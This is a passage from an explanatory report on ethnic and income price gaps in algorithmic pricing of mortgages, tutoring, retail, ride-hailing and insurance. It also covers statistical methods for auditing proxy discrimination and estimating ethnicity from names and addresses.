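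They also trained a machine-learning model to predict each interest rate from the features of the mortgage and the borrower. It explained 84% of the variation in rates on mortgages not used in training, and demographic characteristics had little or no effect on its predictions. But the data lacked credit scores, and the model included the borrower's town and region. If lenders charged more in towns with many minority residents, the difference could appear in the model as an effect of the town rather than of demographic characteristics.

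The sample is too small for firm conclusions about individual ethnic groups. It included only 85 Black borrowers, and the model's typical error was about half a percentage point, so chance alone could move their average rate by about 11 basis points in either direction. That is more than the 7.9-basis-point gap that Bartlett and colleagues found in the United States. The British result makes a large gap between white British borrowers and everyone else unlikely, but a gap for Black borrowers as large as the American one could have gone undetected.

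### Tutoring prices that varied by region

Asian Americans more often faced the higher prices of the tutoring company Princeton Review, and income does not fully explain why. For *Price Discrimination in The Princeton Review's Online SAT Tutoring Service*, Vafa, Haigh and colleagues (2015) entered 32,989 ZIP codes on the company's website. A basic package of online tutoring for the SAT, a US university admission test, cost $2,760 in about three quarters of the ZIP codes and $3,000 or $3,240 in the rest.

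Journalists at ProPublica then collected the prices again and compared them with census data. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin focused on the most expensive package, which cost between $6,600 and $8,400. Asian Americans were 1.8 times as likely as others to live where the company charged more than the lowest price. The highest price was 27% above the lowest, so a later account of the study was wrong to suggest that Asian customers paid almost double.

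Richer areas also tended to have higher prices, so the journalists tested whether income explained the difference. They split ZIP codes into two groups at the national median household income. If Asian Americans saw higher prices only because they lived in richer places, the ratio should have been close to 1 in each group. It was 2.2 in the poorer group and 1.4 in the richer one. Two income groups are a coarse control, but a larger Asian population was also associated with higher prices in a regression that controlled for income and education.

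Region probably explains much of the rest. The company charged its highest price, $8,400, throughout the New York City area and its second-lowest, $7,200, in much of California. Many Asian Americans live in these places. ProPublica's *Asians Nearly Twice as Likely to Get Higher Price From Princeton Review* describes a ZIP code in Flushing, New York, where 70.5% of residents were Asian and the median household income was $41,884. Customers there got the highest price, while those in affluent parts of Dallas got the lowest. The overall result remained similar when the journalists removed New York City's ZIP codes, so it did not depend on New York alone.

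This looks like a regional composition effect. It could also include a proxy effect if the company had raised regional prices because Asian families there were willing to pay more, but nobody outside the company had the data to test this. The company attributed its prices to local costs and competition, and said that tutors usually lived near their students. The Harvard students replied, in effect, that online tutoring can draw on the same tutors everywhere. Figures on tutors' pay would help settle whether the higher prices reflected costs.

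The finding is now more than a decade old. *Investigation Plan* reports that the website no longer worked the same way when Sweeney checked it in November 2019. Two browsers on the same computer showed different prices for the same service, and Sweeney could not establish from a few spot checks whether location still affected the price. The paper proposes a new study but reports no new results by ethnic group.

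### Prices that depended on a rival's shop

In 2012, the office-supply retailer Staples charged online customers in the countryside more. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal simulated visits to its website from different places. Distance from a rival's store explained about 90% of the pricing pattern, according to the Tow Center's *Price Discrimination in Online Commerce*. Customers within 20 miles of a competitor such as OfficeMax tended to get a discount, VentureBeat reported. Prices varied for about a third of the more than 1,000 products the reporters tested, and the higher price averaged about 8% more than the discounted one.

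Areas with discounts had higher average incomes, although prices followed distance from a rival's store, not income. The company said its prices varied with costs such as rent and labour, BGR reported. Those costs could explain some differences between shops, but it is hard to see why they would follow that distance so closely.

The reporters did not analyse ethnicity. The blog post mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013) guessed that the prices were also correlated with race, because American ZIP codes are highly segregated. There may well have been a correlation, but it did not necessarily disadvantage minorities. Rural Americans are more often white than city residents, so a discount for people near several large shops could favour minority customers on average. If a rule mainly affects poor people in the majority, it can burden the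 poor without burdening an ethnic minority that is poorer than average.

### Retail prices since 2025

Newer tests show that online prices differ between customers, but they provide almost no evidence about ethnic groups. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers in four American cities check prices on the grocery delivery app Instacart for the same products from the same shops at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, with differences of up to 23%. The organisations compared individual shoppers, not ethnic groups. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random, and it stopped these price experiments in December 2025.

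If prices varied randomly, no ethnic group paid more on average during the tests. One group could end up paying more afterwards if a seller uses the results to set lasting prices by area, as Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests the Princeton Review may have done.

News publishers also personalise prices. SAN's *How companies are using AI to set individual prices* describes renewal notices from the New Jersey news site NJ.com. On social media, one subscriber posted a notice for $130 a year, with a disclosure that an algorithm had used personal data to set the price, and others reported $145 and $175. The posts show that such pricing exists, but they come from only a few people, whose subscriptions may not have been identical, so they cannot show who pays more.

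No retail price test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded customers' ethnicity. Campaigners tend to describe who pays more in terms of income. Consumer Watchdog's *Surveillance Price Gouging* (2024) concludes that richer people now generally pay less. Its evidence includes a study of broadband offers to 1.1 million addresses, in which the poorest people got the worst deals. One exception is the Princeton Review, which charged more in rich areas, so income alone is not enough to predict who will pay more under a new pricing algorithm.

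### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft raise fares when riders want more cars than are available. Chicago required them to publish trip data. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2020) used this data to compare fares between neighbourhoods. The study started with about 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019 and kept about 68 million after excluding shared rides and incomplete records.

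For each neighbourhood, they calculated the average fare per mile and compared it with census figures on the residents. They split the neighbourhoods at many different values *t* of each characteristic, such as 20% or 50% non-white residents, and calculated

*d* = (average fare per mile below *t* − average fare per mile above *t*) / standard deviation of fares

For the share of non-white residents, the weighted average of the results was −0.32 for trips ending in a neighbourhood and −0.22 for trips starting there. Fares were therefore lower where fewer residents were non-white, by about a third and a fifth of a standard deviation respectively, which is by convention a fairly small difference. For the share of residents below the poverty line, the averages were −0.28 and −0.19.

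People took fewer trips per square metre in poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods, so high demand does not readily explain the higher fares. Trips ending there did take longer per mile, which raises the fare. Pandey and Caliskan also suggest that drivers may avoid these areas, through prejudice or fear of crime, or because the companies pay them bonuses to drive elsewhere. A shortage of drivers can then push up fares even where few people want a ride. The researchers could not test this because the companies publish data on completed trips, but not on ride requests or the number of available drivers.

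*Uber and Lyft pricing algorithms charge more in non-white areas* (Lu, 2020) reports Uber and Lyft's objection that the study left out factors such as the time of day and the purpose of the trip. The objection has some force, and trip length may also matter. If a fare were $2 plus $1 a mile, a two-mile trip would cost $2 a mile and a ten-mile trip $1.20 a mile. Neighbourhoods where people take short trips would therefore have higher average fares per mile even if every rider paid by the same formula. Taxis also charge a base fare, but their fares per mile showed no significant link with the share of non-white residents. That makes trip length a less convincing explanation, though people may use taxis for different journeys.

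Some of the study's other results changed between versions. Lu's June 2020 article reported higher fares in neighbourhoods with less educated residents and cheaper homes. In the May 2021 version of the study, fares were higher where residents had more education, and trips starting in areas with cheaper homes cost less per mile. Fares were higher in mostly non-white neighbourhoods in both versions, but the reversals are a reason for caution about how well the method separates one characteristic from another.

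Even a firm result about neighbourhoods would not show what different riders pay. As with the bookshop's prices by street, the gap between ethnic groups depends on the share of each group's travel that is in the more expensive areas. People who hail a car in a poor neighbourhood may be visitors or its better-off residents, and Pandey and Caliskan warn against inferring riders' characteristics from the neighbourhood.

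Because the study excluded shared rides, it also missed a price increase that probably fell mainly on minorities. Vice's *UberPool Fare Hikes Hit Low-Income Neighborhoods in Chicago Hardest, Analysis Shows* describes a Reuters analysis which found that fares for shared rides had risen sharply while fares for single riders stayed stable. People booked most shared rides in low-income, mainly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods. A higher price for the cheapest option can burden a poorer group even if the price is the same across the city.

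Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) later compared ride-hailing and taxi fares in Chicago in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*. They trained a model on about 81 million ride-hailing trips, mostly from 2023, and estimated what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost through an app. They found insufficient evidence that ride-hailing was more expensive than taxis. They did not compare riders or neighbourhoods by ethnicity, so the Chicago evidence on ethnicity still dates from 2018 and 2019.

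### Was income the channel?

| Case | Whose ethnicity the researchers knew | Role of income or wealth |
|---|---|---|
| US mortgages, Bartlett and colleagues | Borrowers | Not through default risk; possibly through comparing fewer offers |
| US default predictions, Fuster and colleagues | Borrowers | Probably large, because financial characteristics drive the predictions |
| British mortgages, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues | Borrowers | Minority borrowers had higher incomes, and there was almost no rate gap |
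| Princeton Review, 2015 | Residents of each ZIP code | Higher prices in richer areas, but income does not fully explain the gap; region probably matters too |
| Staples, 2012 | Nobody's | Higher prices in poorer areas, but because of distance from rivals |
| Chicago fares, 2018–2019 | Residents of each neighbourhood | Unknown, because the study tested poverty and ethnicity separately |

The three mortgage studies have data on individual borrowers because American lenders must report applicants' race and the FCA could use its own survey. Shops and ride-hailing companies don't have to report their customers' race, so researchers have had to use data on the residents of an area instead of individual customers.

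Researchers could still learn more from Chicago's published trips by comparing equally poor neighbourhoods with different shares of non-white residents, as the ProPublica journalists did more roughly with their two income bands. If fares no longer differed, poverty or something closely tied to it would be the likelier explanation. If fares were still higher where more residents were non-white, a shortage of drivers in those areas would become a stronger candidate, but only the companies' records of requests and available cars could confirm it.

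## How can a proxy effect be detected in a pricing algorithm?

The FCA could not check British insurers' cost estimates for a proxy effect because it had neither the insurers' models nor their customers' ethnicity. An auditor with both, along with every customer's price and claims, can try to predict ethnicity from the rating variables, see how a variable's weight changes when ethnicity is added to the model, or compare the prices of customers who are alike in the ways that may legitimately affect price. These tests measure different things, so the same tariff can pass one and fail another.

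### Predicting ethnicity from the rating variables

The auditor fits a model that estimates

h(*x*) = P(D = 1 | *x*)

which is the probability that a customer with rating characteristics *x* belongs to the minority. The auditor then compares the predictions with customers' actual ethnicity.

In the worked example with 1,000 insurance customers, *h* is 1/8 for a high income and 1/3 for a low one. An auditor guessing each customer's group from income would always guess "majority" and be right for 80% of customers, the same share as without knowing income. If the auditor also knows who uses the messaging app, the best guess is "minority" for users and "majority" for non-users, which is right for 88%. R², the share of the variation in ethnicity that the variables explain, is more informative than the share of correct guesses, because the size of the proxy effect depends on R².

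An average score can also hide a single category that is a strong proxy. Weerts and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their census data, a person's relationship to the householder scores 0.271 as a proxy for sex, although the label "husband" identifies men almost perfectly. The score is low because the other labels are less informative about sex. Weerts and colleagues therefore count how often each pair of values occurs together. Variables that are harmless individually may also form a proxy in combination, so the auditor should test them jointly as well as one by one.

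A high score shows that the variables could act as a proxy, but not that they do so in the price. A proxy effect also requires the groups to differ in cost when those variables are equal, which this test does not check.

A low score is more informative to the auditor than a high one, because if the rating variables together cannot predict ethnicity at all, there can be no proxy effect, however much the groups' costs differ.

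### Fitting the model with and without ethnicity

The coefficient-shift test measures how much of a variable's weight comes from ethnicity. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, developed a framework for variables such as ZIP codes and credit scores, which correlate with characteristics that a model may not use. To apply the test to an insurer, the auditor fits two models to the same customers:

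cost = *a* + φW + γX

cost = *a*′ + φ′W + κD + γ′X

W is the suspected proxy, X stands for the other rating variables, and D is ethnicity. Adding ethnicity to the model shifts W's weight by φ − φ′. If this shift is not zero, W's weight in the model without ethnicity captured part of the cost difference between the ethnic groups.

In the worked example, the weight of low income falls from €112.50 to €100, a shift of 11%, and κ is €60.

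If the insurer also uses the messaging app, the test gives a smaller shift for income, even though the total proxy effect is about seven times as large. In a model that adds the effects of income and app use, low income has a weight of about €107 and app use one of about €35. Adding ethnicity to the model reduces these weights to €100 and zero. App use now accounts for part of the proxy effect that income had before, so an auditor who tested only income would conclude that the problem had shrunk. With fifty weak proxies, each shift might look unimportant.

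The auditor has to fit both models to what customers cost the insurer, not to what they pay. In the worked example, the price is exactly €407.50 plus €112.50 for a low income. If the auditor fits the two models to prices, the weight on low income stays at €112.50 and ethnicity gets a weight of zero, because the price formula doesn't contain it, so the test shows no proxy effect. When the models are fitted to prices, a weight can change only if the auditor's model leaves out something the insurer uses or has a different mathematical form from the insurer's formula.

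Even with costs as the outcome, the test does not check the cost data, so it cannot distinguish a real difference in claims from an error in the insurer's estimates.

### Comparing prices at equal legitimate factors

Conditional demographic parity means that average prices are equal across groups among customers with the same legitimate rating factors. The auditor tests it with a single regression:

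price = *a* + βD + γL

L stands for the legitimate factors, and β is the average price difference between minority and majority customers who are equal in those factors. The test rightly uses price as the outcome, so it also picks up profit margins that a cost model doesn't contain. A positive β shows that the chosen factors don't explain the whole price gap, but not whether the rest comes from a proxy effect, a margin or a real risk that the auditor left out of L.

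The result depends heavily on what the auditor includes in L. The table gives β for the worked example under the original tariff and under one that also uses the app.

| Factors held equal | Price based on income | Price based on income and app use |
|---|---|---|
| None | €33.75 | €57.70 |
| Income | €0 | about €25.50 |
| Income and app use | €0 | €0 |

If a minority pays more because it is poorer, controlling for income removes that effect from the estimated price gap. An auditor therefore has to leave income out to measure this effect, but include it to test whether equally poor customers pay the same whatever their ethnicity. Like the FCA's regression, neither version shows how much of the surcharge on low income arises because income acts as a proxy for ethnicity.

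An insurer that chooses its own controls can make the measured gap disappear, because any tariff that does not use ethnicity will show a β of zero if the audit controls for every factor in the tariff in the right form. But an auditor who allows no controls will count the whole composition effect as a failure, even where it reflects real costs.

Under European law, a claimant may rely on the whole price gap to show a disadvantage, which suggests that an auditor could first measure the gap without controls. The insurer would then add one factor at a time and justify each, so a judge could see how much of the gap is justified only if income is accepted as a legitimate factor. New York's guidance to insurers lists several measures of disparity, but Huang and Hooker point out that it does not settle whether to adjust them for legitimate factors.

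### Colorado's draft test

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, a 2023 draft rule for life insurers, combined a price comparison with a coefficient-shift test. Insurers would estimate customers' race from their names and addresses, then compare premiums per $1,000 of cover for Hispanic, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander customers with those for white customers. They could control for policy type, amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use, but not for income or health.

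Testing would continue only if the difference was both statistically significant and large. Significant meant a p-value below 0.05, so a difference at least that big would occur less than 5% of the time if the groups really paid the same. Large meant at least 5% of the average premium, or at least five percentage points for decisions to accept or reject applicants.

An insurer above both thresholds would fit two regressions containing all its variables, one with race and one without. If there was "any difference" between them in the weight of an external variable, such as a credit score or home ownership, the draft deemed that variable unfairly discriminatory and required the insurer to fix the problem. Income that applicants stated on the form counted as a traditional factor, so a change in its weight did not trigger this requirement. A life insurer could therefore have priced by declared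 income with less regulatory risk than by credit score, even if both burdened the same ethnic group.

A more basic flaw is that the draft's regressions used premiums as the outcome. In the worked example, the average customer pays €448, so the gap of €33.75 is 7.5% of the average price. If the insurer had bought its income data from a broker, it would have had to go on to the regressions. It would have passed them despite its proxy effect, because income's weight in the premium does not change when ethnicity is added.

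Most real tariffs multiply their factors instead of adding them, so a simple regression fits them imperfectly. Adding race to the regression would then nearly always change at least one weight slightly. Because the draft set no minimum for this change, a difference of one cent would have been enough to flag a variable as a proxy. The procedure was therefore too strict for tariffs that the regression did not match, and it was too lenient for the rest.

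The thresholds for the initial price gap are more sensible. The 5% minimum prevents a large insurer from failing the test over a trivial gap that is statistically significant only because the insurer has millions of customers. But a small insurer with few Black customers could have a 15% gap and stop testing because the gap was not statistically significant.

### Why the usual margins of error are wrong

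An auditor judges whether a gap is significant by dividing it by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another. Huang and Hooker argue in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that the usual formula for the standard error is wrong for pricing algorithms.

The usual formula treats the gap between each observation and the regression's prediction as random noise of the same typical size for everyone. Claims are random in this sense, because one of two identical drivers may be unlucky. But a pricing algorithm gives the same customer the same price every time. Its prices differ from the auditor's predictions because the auditor's model is simpler than the insurer's, and the gaps may be systematically larger in some places, such as minority neighbourhoods.

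For a regression with customer characteristics X, the usual formula for the variance of the estimated weights, whose square roots are the standard errors, is

σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹

and the corrected one is

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ *xᵢxᵢ*ᵀ*rᵢ*²) (XᵀX)⁻¹

Here *xᵢ* contains the characteristics of customer *i*, and *rᵢ* is the distance between that customer's price and the prediction. The usual formula applies one average squared distance, σ², to all customers, while the corrected formula uses each customer's own squared distance. Statisticians have long used the corrected formula for outcomes whose noise varies in size. Huang and Hooker use a version that also increases the distances for unusual customers, because a regression tends to fit their prices artificially well.

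For the coefficient-shift test, the auditor needs the standard error of a difference between two estimates. Its square is

Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2 Cov(φ̂, φ̂′)

According to Huang and Hooker, the standard practice is to treat the two estimates as independent, which drops the last term. But both estimates come from the same prices, so they tend to be too high or too low together. If someone weighs a suitcase full and then empty on faulty scales, both weights are wrong, but the difference between them may still be the right weight for the contents. Similarly, the auditor can know the shift between the two estimates much more precisely than either estimate.

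This correction is right, but it applies even when prices are noisy. Two regressions on the same customers' claims also give related estimates, so an auditor should include the last term there too. Without that term, the formula is a rather weak standard of comparison.

### A test with three verdicts

An insurer normally passes a significance test if the data do not prove a gap, which favours insurers with little data. Huang and Hooker instead use an equivalence test, which researchers developed to show that two drugs act alike. The regulator sets a tolerance, and the insurer passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller than that tolerance.

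The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, a range of values that are compatible with the data. The insurer passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the verdict is insufficient information, and the auditor must collect more data. With a tolerance of €20 in either direction, the two approaches could give these results:

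| Confidence interval for the gap | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| €5 to €12 | Gap found | Pass |
| €25 to €40 | Gap found | Fail |
| €10 to €30 | Gap found | Insufficient information |
| −€30 to €60 | No gap found | Insufficient information |

The small insurer with few Black customers would probably fall in the last row, so it could no longer stop testing. A large insurer with a trivial gap can get a favorable result, which a significance test cannot provide.

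An insurer needs more quotes to prove compliance the closer its true gap is to the tolerance. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the two. If the tolerance is 5%, an insurer with a true gap of 4% needs about four times as many quotes as one with a gap of 3%, other things being equal.

Huang and Hooker also want auditors to fix the controls, tolerances and formulas before seeing any results. Otherwise an auditor could try several sets of controls and report only the most convenient one. They recommend requesting all quotes within a short period, because the insurer might update its algorithm partway through.

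The coefficient-shift test instead flags a variable if its shift is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the variable's original weight. The 10% threshold is a judgment call. Income in the worked example shifts by 11%, so it would only just be flagged.

### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker tried the method on quotes that ProPublica collected in Illinois for its 2017 study. The data contain one annual liability premium from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 ZIP codes. Every quote is for a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the ZIP codes, at least half the residents were not white.

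The average quote was $482 in these minority ZIP codes, about 35% more than the $356 average in the others. Average claims costs per insured car were only about 12% higher. After Huang and Hooker controlled for those costs and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago, the remaining difference ranged from 9% at Garrison to 43% at Metropolitan Property and Casualty. At the average premium of $370, that is $34 to $158 a year.

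All 34 insurers failed the equivalence test. The usual standard errors also gave a significant gap for every insurer, so the result did not depend on the correction. The corrected standard errors ranged from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the usual ones, which means the usual formula overstated the uncertainty for some insurers and understated it for others.

The result depended on the tolerance. Huang and Hooker required each insurer to meet both Colorado's limit of 5% of the average premium and a benchmark from employment law, a ratio of at least 0.80 between the groups' premiums. All 34 insurers exceeded the 5% limit. Based on the published confidence intervals, a regulator using only the ratio would have passed 17 of them, failed nine and had too little information to judge the other eight.

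In the coefficient-shift test, Huang and Hooker checked how much the weight of local claims costs changed when they added the minority status of the ZIP code. With the old standard-error formula, the shift was not significant for any insurer. The corrected standard errors were 92% smaller on average, and all 34 shifts became significant. Sixteen also exceeded the 10% threshold, with the largest at 22%. The number of insurers flagged also depends on the threshold. At 11%, only 11 would have been flagged, and at 9%, at least 22.

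The sixteen flags are weaker evidence of proxying than they seem. Huang and Hooker used prices as the outcome, so the test cannot show whether an insurer's cost model contains a proxy effect. The shift also follows mechanically from the price gap, because under the formula for omitted-variable bias it equals the price gap at equal risk multiplied by a number that depends only on the ZIP codes. That number is about 0.09 for every insurer because they all quoted in the same ZIP codes.

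An insurer is flagged when its price gap is large relative to how much its prices rise with local claims costs. USAA Casualty was flagged with a gap of $35 a year because its quotes rose little with those costs. The two State Farm companies were not flagged, although their gap was $92.

Huang and Hooker list several limits:

- The quotes compare neighbourhoods, not individual customers, and concern a single type of driver.
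- Minority status comes from the census.
- The claims costs are averages for the whole industry from 2012 to 2014, while the quotes date from 2017.
- Approved rating factors missing from the data might explain part of the gap.

The most serious limitation is probably the use of average claims costs. These averages measure each insurer's own risk imprecisely, and a regression adjusts too little for a factor that is measured imprecisely. Since minority ZIP codes have higher claims costs, part of the gap may reflect real differences in risk. The corrected standard errors don't solve this problem, because they measure only how precisely the auditor has estimated the gap.

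### Tracing the effect to variables and customers

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) presents a formal test of whether a credit-scoring model is fair, and a way to identify the variables responsible if it is not. Lenders can use those variables to make the model fairer while keeping most of its accuracy. Huang and Hooker object that this is still a significance test, so a lender may pass simply because it has few minority applicants.

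Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, divide a variable's influence on the price into a direct part and a proxy part. For a variable *xᵢ* that changes smoothly, such as age, the proxy part is

∂h(*x*)/∂*xᵢ* × [μ(*x*, 1) − μ(*x*, 0)]

The first factor is how quickly the probability of belonging to the minority changes with the variable. If the variable has only two values, this is the difference in probability between them. The second factor is the difference in expected cost between the groups for otherwise identical customers. For low income in the worked example, the calculation gives €12.50, the same as the coefficient-shift test.

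They applied the method to two sets of insurance data with gender as the protected characteristic and found weak but detectable proxy effects. In the first, which covered motor insurance, age was the only clearly significant predictor of gender. Each additional year lowered the odds that a driver was a woman by only about 1%, so age was a weak proxy for gender. An insurer could use such a result to show that a proxy effect exists but is too small to matter. Proxy effects for ethnicity may well be larger where neighbourhoods are segregated.

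Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, measure the proxy effect for each customer instead of each variable. They take the customer's unaware price, subtract the discrimination-free price, which uses the same group weights for everyone, and call the difference proxy vulnerability. This measure covers all variables at once and works with flexible models that have no simple coefficients to compare.

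In the worked example, the minority makes up 20% of customers, so the discrimination-free prices are €412 for a high income and €512 for a low one. Compared with these prices, low-income customers pay €8 too much because of proxying, and high-income customers pay €4.50 too little. When the tariff includes use of the messaging app, low-income customers who use the app pay €36 too much. These customers include 24 from the majority, whom the model classes as probable members of the minority.

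Côté and colleagues tested the method on about 768,000 vehicles insured in Québec in 2016 and 2017. Their sensitive characteristic was a low credit score, not ethnicity, and they had 16 other variables. They calculated that if the insurer left the credit score out, most customers would get a small rebate because of proxying, but some would pay 15% to 30% too much.

To identify these customers, they used a decision tree, which repeatedly splits customers into groups by whichever variable best separates high values from low ones. The worst-affected group was drivers with less than three years' experience and no property insurance. They made up 1.6% of customers and would typically pay about CA$70 a year too much, compared with average claims of CA$540. About 82% of them had a low credit score. The rest had good credit but would still pay an average of CA$63 too much.

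A comparison of the two credit groups' average prices would miss this concentration. The Québec data also suggest a connection with ethnicity, though this was not tested. One of the areas with high proxy vulnerability was Montréal-Nord, where immigrants made up 42% of residents.

The toolbox can also compare the prices customers actually pay with the discrimination-free price, which brings profit margins back into the analysis. Côté and colleagues did this with an altered version of the insurer's tariff, to protect confidential information, so their results don't show whether the insurer's real prices discriminate. They also ignored the uncertainty in their estimates. A CA$70 overcharge for a small group could be partly due to chance in the sample, and an auditor would need a confidence interval for it before asking the insurer to change its prices.

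## How can anyone test a price when customers' ethnicity is not recorded?

An auditor looking for a proxy effect needs to know which customers belong to the minority, and most sellers have never asked. Barakov and colleagues report that British motor insurers told the FCA they do not collect data on ethnicity. Insurers have little reason to, because they are not allowed to price by ethnicity, customers may resent the question, and data that revealed a price gap would help anyone who sued. To prevent discrimination, American credit law generally bars lenders from collecting applicants' race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where another statute requires it. The ban also makes discrimination harder to detect.

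Auditors have tried estimating customers' ethnicity from names and addresses, comparing prices between neighbourhoods, and requesting test quotes. They can also collect customers' ethnicity without letting the seller see it.

### Estimating ethnicity from a name and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates the probability that a person belongs to an ethnic group from their surname and where they live. For a person with surname *s* in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

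P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group's members who live in that area. The sum in the denominator runs over all groups.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname in the invented town belong to the minority. As before, 60% of minority households and 35% of majority households live in North. The probability that a household in North with this surname belongs to the minority is

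0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.35) = 63%

A household in South with the same surname has a 38% probability of belonging to the minority. BIFSG also multiplies each group's term by the share of that group with the person's first name. If the first name is twice as common in the minority as in the majority, the probabilities rise to 77% in North and 55% in South.

Both methods assume that within an ethnic group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other.

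### Errors that follow the postcode

Auditors often assign each person to their most probable group. An auditor would then label every household with this surname as minority in North and majority in South. The insurer charges €600 in North and €400 in South, so the auditor would find a gap of €200, although the true gap among these households is €50.

The label now only identifies the customer's postcode. The same problem occurs to a lesser degree whenever address is related to income and the seller prices by either. A poor majority household is more likely to live among minority neighbours, so the method is more likely to label it as minority. The method is also more likely to label a well-off minority household in South as majority. Its errors therefore depend partly on income, which the auditor is trying to distinguish from ethnicity.

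The auditor can avoid this exaggeration by keeping the probabilities and counting each household in North as 63% minority and 37% majority. This gives the correct gap of €50, because the price depends only on the postcode. But suppose minority households also pay €30 more than majority households in the same postcode, perhaps because more of them park on the street. The true gap is €80, but the auditor would estimate only about €52. Households with the same surname and postcode have the same probability, so the estimate leaves out most of the difference between neighbours.

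### A test on 1.85 million voters

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) measured such errors using North Carolina's voter register, which contains voters' names and self-reported race. They estimated each voter's race with BIFSG and chose the most probable group. They then gave each voter the average monthly car insurance quote for a person of the same gender and similar age in the same ZIP code. All the quotes were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord.

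BIFSG put 81% of voters in the right group, but it labelled almost a third of Black voters as white. About 22% of the voters it labelled Black were white.

Mislabelling some voters' race shrinks the measured price gap. By self-reported race, quotes for Black voters were $2.66 a month higher than for white voters. If everyone's quote had equalled the average for their reported group, voters labelled Black, who included some white voters, would have averaged $2.08 above the white average. Voters labelled white would have averaged $0.37 above it, because the label included some voters from other groups. The gap between the labels would have been $1.71, about 36% smaller than the gap by self-reported race.

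With the actual quotes, however, the estimated gap was $3.42, 29% too large. The table shows each group's gap compared with white voters, in dollars a month. The controls are age, gender, and the ZIP code's median income, poverty and unemployment.

| Group | Reported race | Estimated race | Reported race, with controls | Estimated race, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
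| Hispanic | 3.55 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The estimated gap for Black voters was too large because BIFSG's labelling errors depended on the neighbourhood. For every 100 Black voters that a ZIP code had above the state's average share, BIFSG's count rose by about 122. White voters mislabelled as Black therefore tended to live in ZIP codes with many Black residents, where quotes were higher, and Black voters mislabelled as white tended to live in whiter ZIP codes, where quotes were lower. The estimate for Black voters was still 31% too large after controlling for local income, poverty and unemployment.

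An error of this size could change the result of a test. Colorado's draft rule for life insurers sets the limit at 5% of the average premium. A true gap of 4% would be below that limit, but an estimate 29% too large would exceed it.

The size and direction of the error will differ in other settings. These quotes varied only by ZIP code, age and gender, so location mattered more than it would in a tariff that also used each driver's credit score and claims record. Where prices differ more between neighbours, the estimate could easily be too small. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which BISG overstated the racial gaps, and a study of loan approvals in which using estimated race understated them.

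American regulators have nonetheless relied on such estimates. In 2013 the federal credit regulator and the Justice Department ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers in a case that used estimated race. Republican staff in Congress later called the regulator's work "junk science". The law firm Debevoise objects in *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) that BIFSG would introduce a significant error rate into insurance tests. The North Carolina results support that objection, though they do not make the method useless. An auditor could treat a large estimated gap as a reason to collect better data, or calculate the range of gaps compatible with the names and addresses.

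### How well would this work in Europe?

BISG requires data on how common each surname is in each ethnic group, which the US Census Bureau publishes. Many European countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, do not ask about ethnicity in their census. A Dutch auditor could perhaps use country of birth instead, but would then be estimating migration background and miss many grandchildren of immigrants.

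Names also separate some groups much better than others. A Turkish or Bangladeshi surname is informative, but many Black Caribbean people in Britain have English surnames, and many Roma share the majority's surnames. For these groups, BISG would have to rely mostly on the address, so its errors would depend more on location.

Britain has census data on ethnicity for small areas, so the method is more feasible there. Thompsons Solicitors' *Ethnic Penalties in Motor Insurance Premiums* used a commercial classification called Origins, which sorts people into about 250 groups, and combined these into the census categories. The firm estimated the minority share of each postcode area and compared it with average premiums. Actuarial Post's *Car insurers deny ethnicity slur on pricing* reports that the insurers' trade body called the analysis flawed and said premiums were higher in some areas because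 claims were. The objection about claims would apply even if the firm had known every resident's ethnicity.

### What neighbourhood averages can hide

In its motor insurance study, the FCA used a simpler substitute for ethnicity, the census share of minority residents in each customer's neighbourhood. An auditor can use this measure without estimating anyone's ethnicity, but a pattern across neighbourhoods may not hold for the people who live in them. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy.

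Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 customers each. In the first, 10% belong to the minority and the average premium is €500. In the second, 50% do and the average is €540. A straight line through these two points implies that a wholly minority neighbourhood would pay €100 more than a wholly majority one. At least three sets of individual prices would produce the same averages:

| Majority, first area | Minority, first area | Majority, second area | Minority, second area | Minority's average minus majority's |
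|---|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | €500 | €540 | €540 | +€19 |
| €490 | €590 | €490 | €590 | +€100 |
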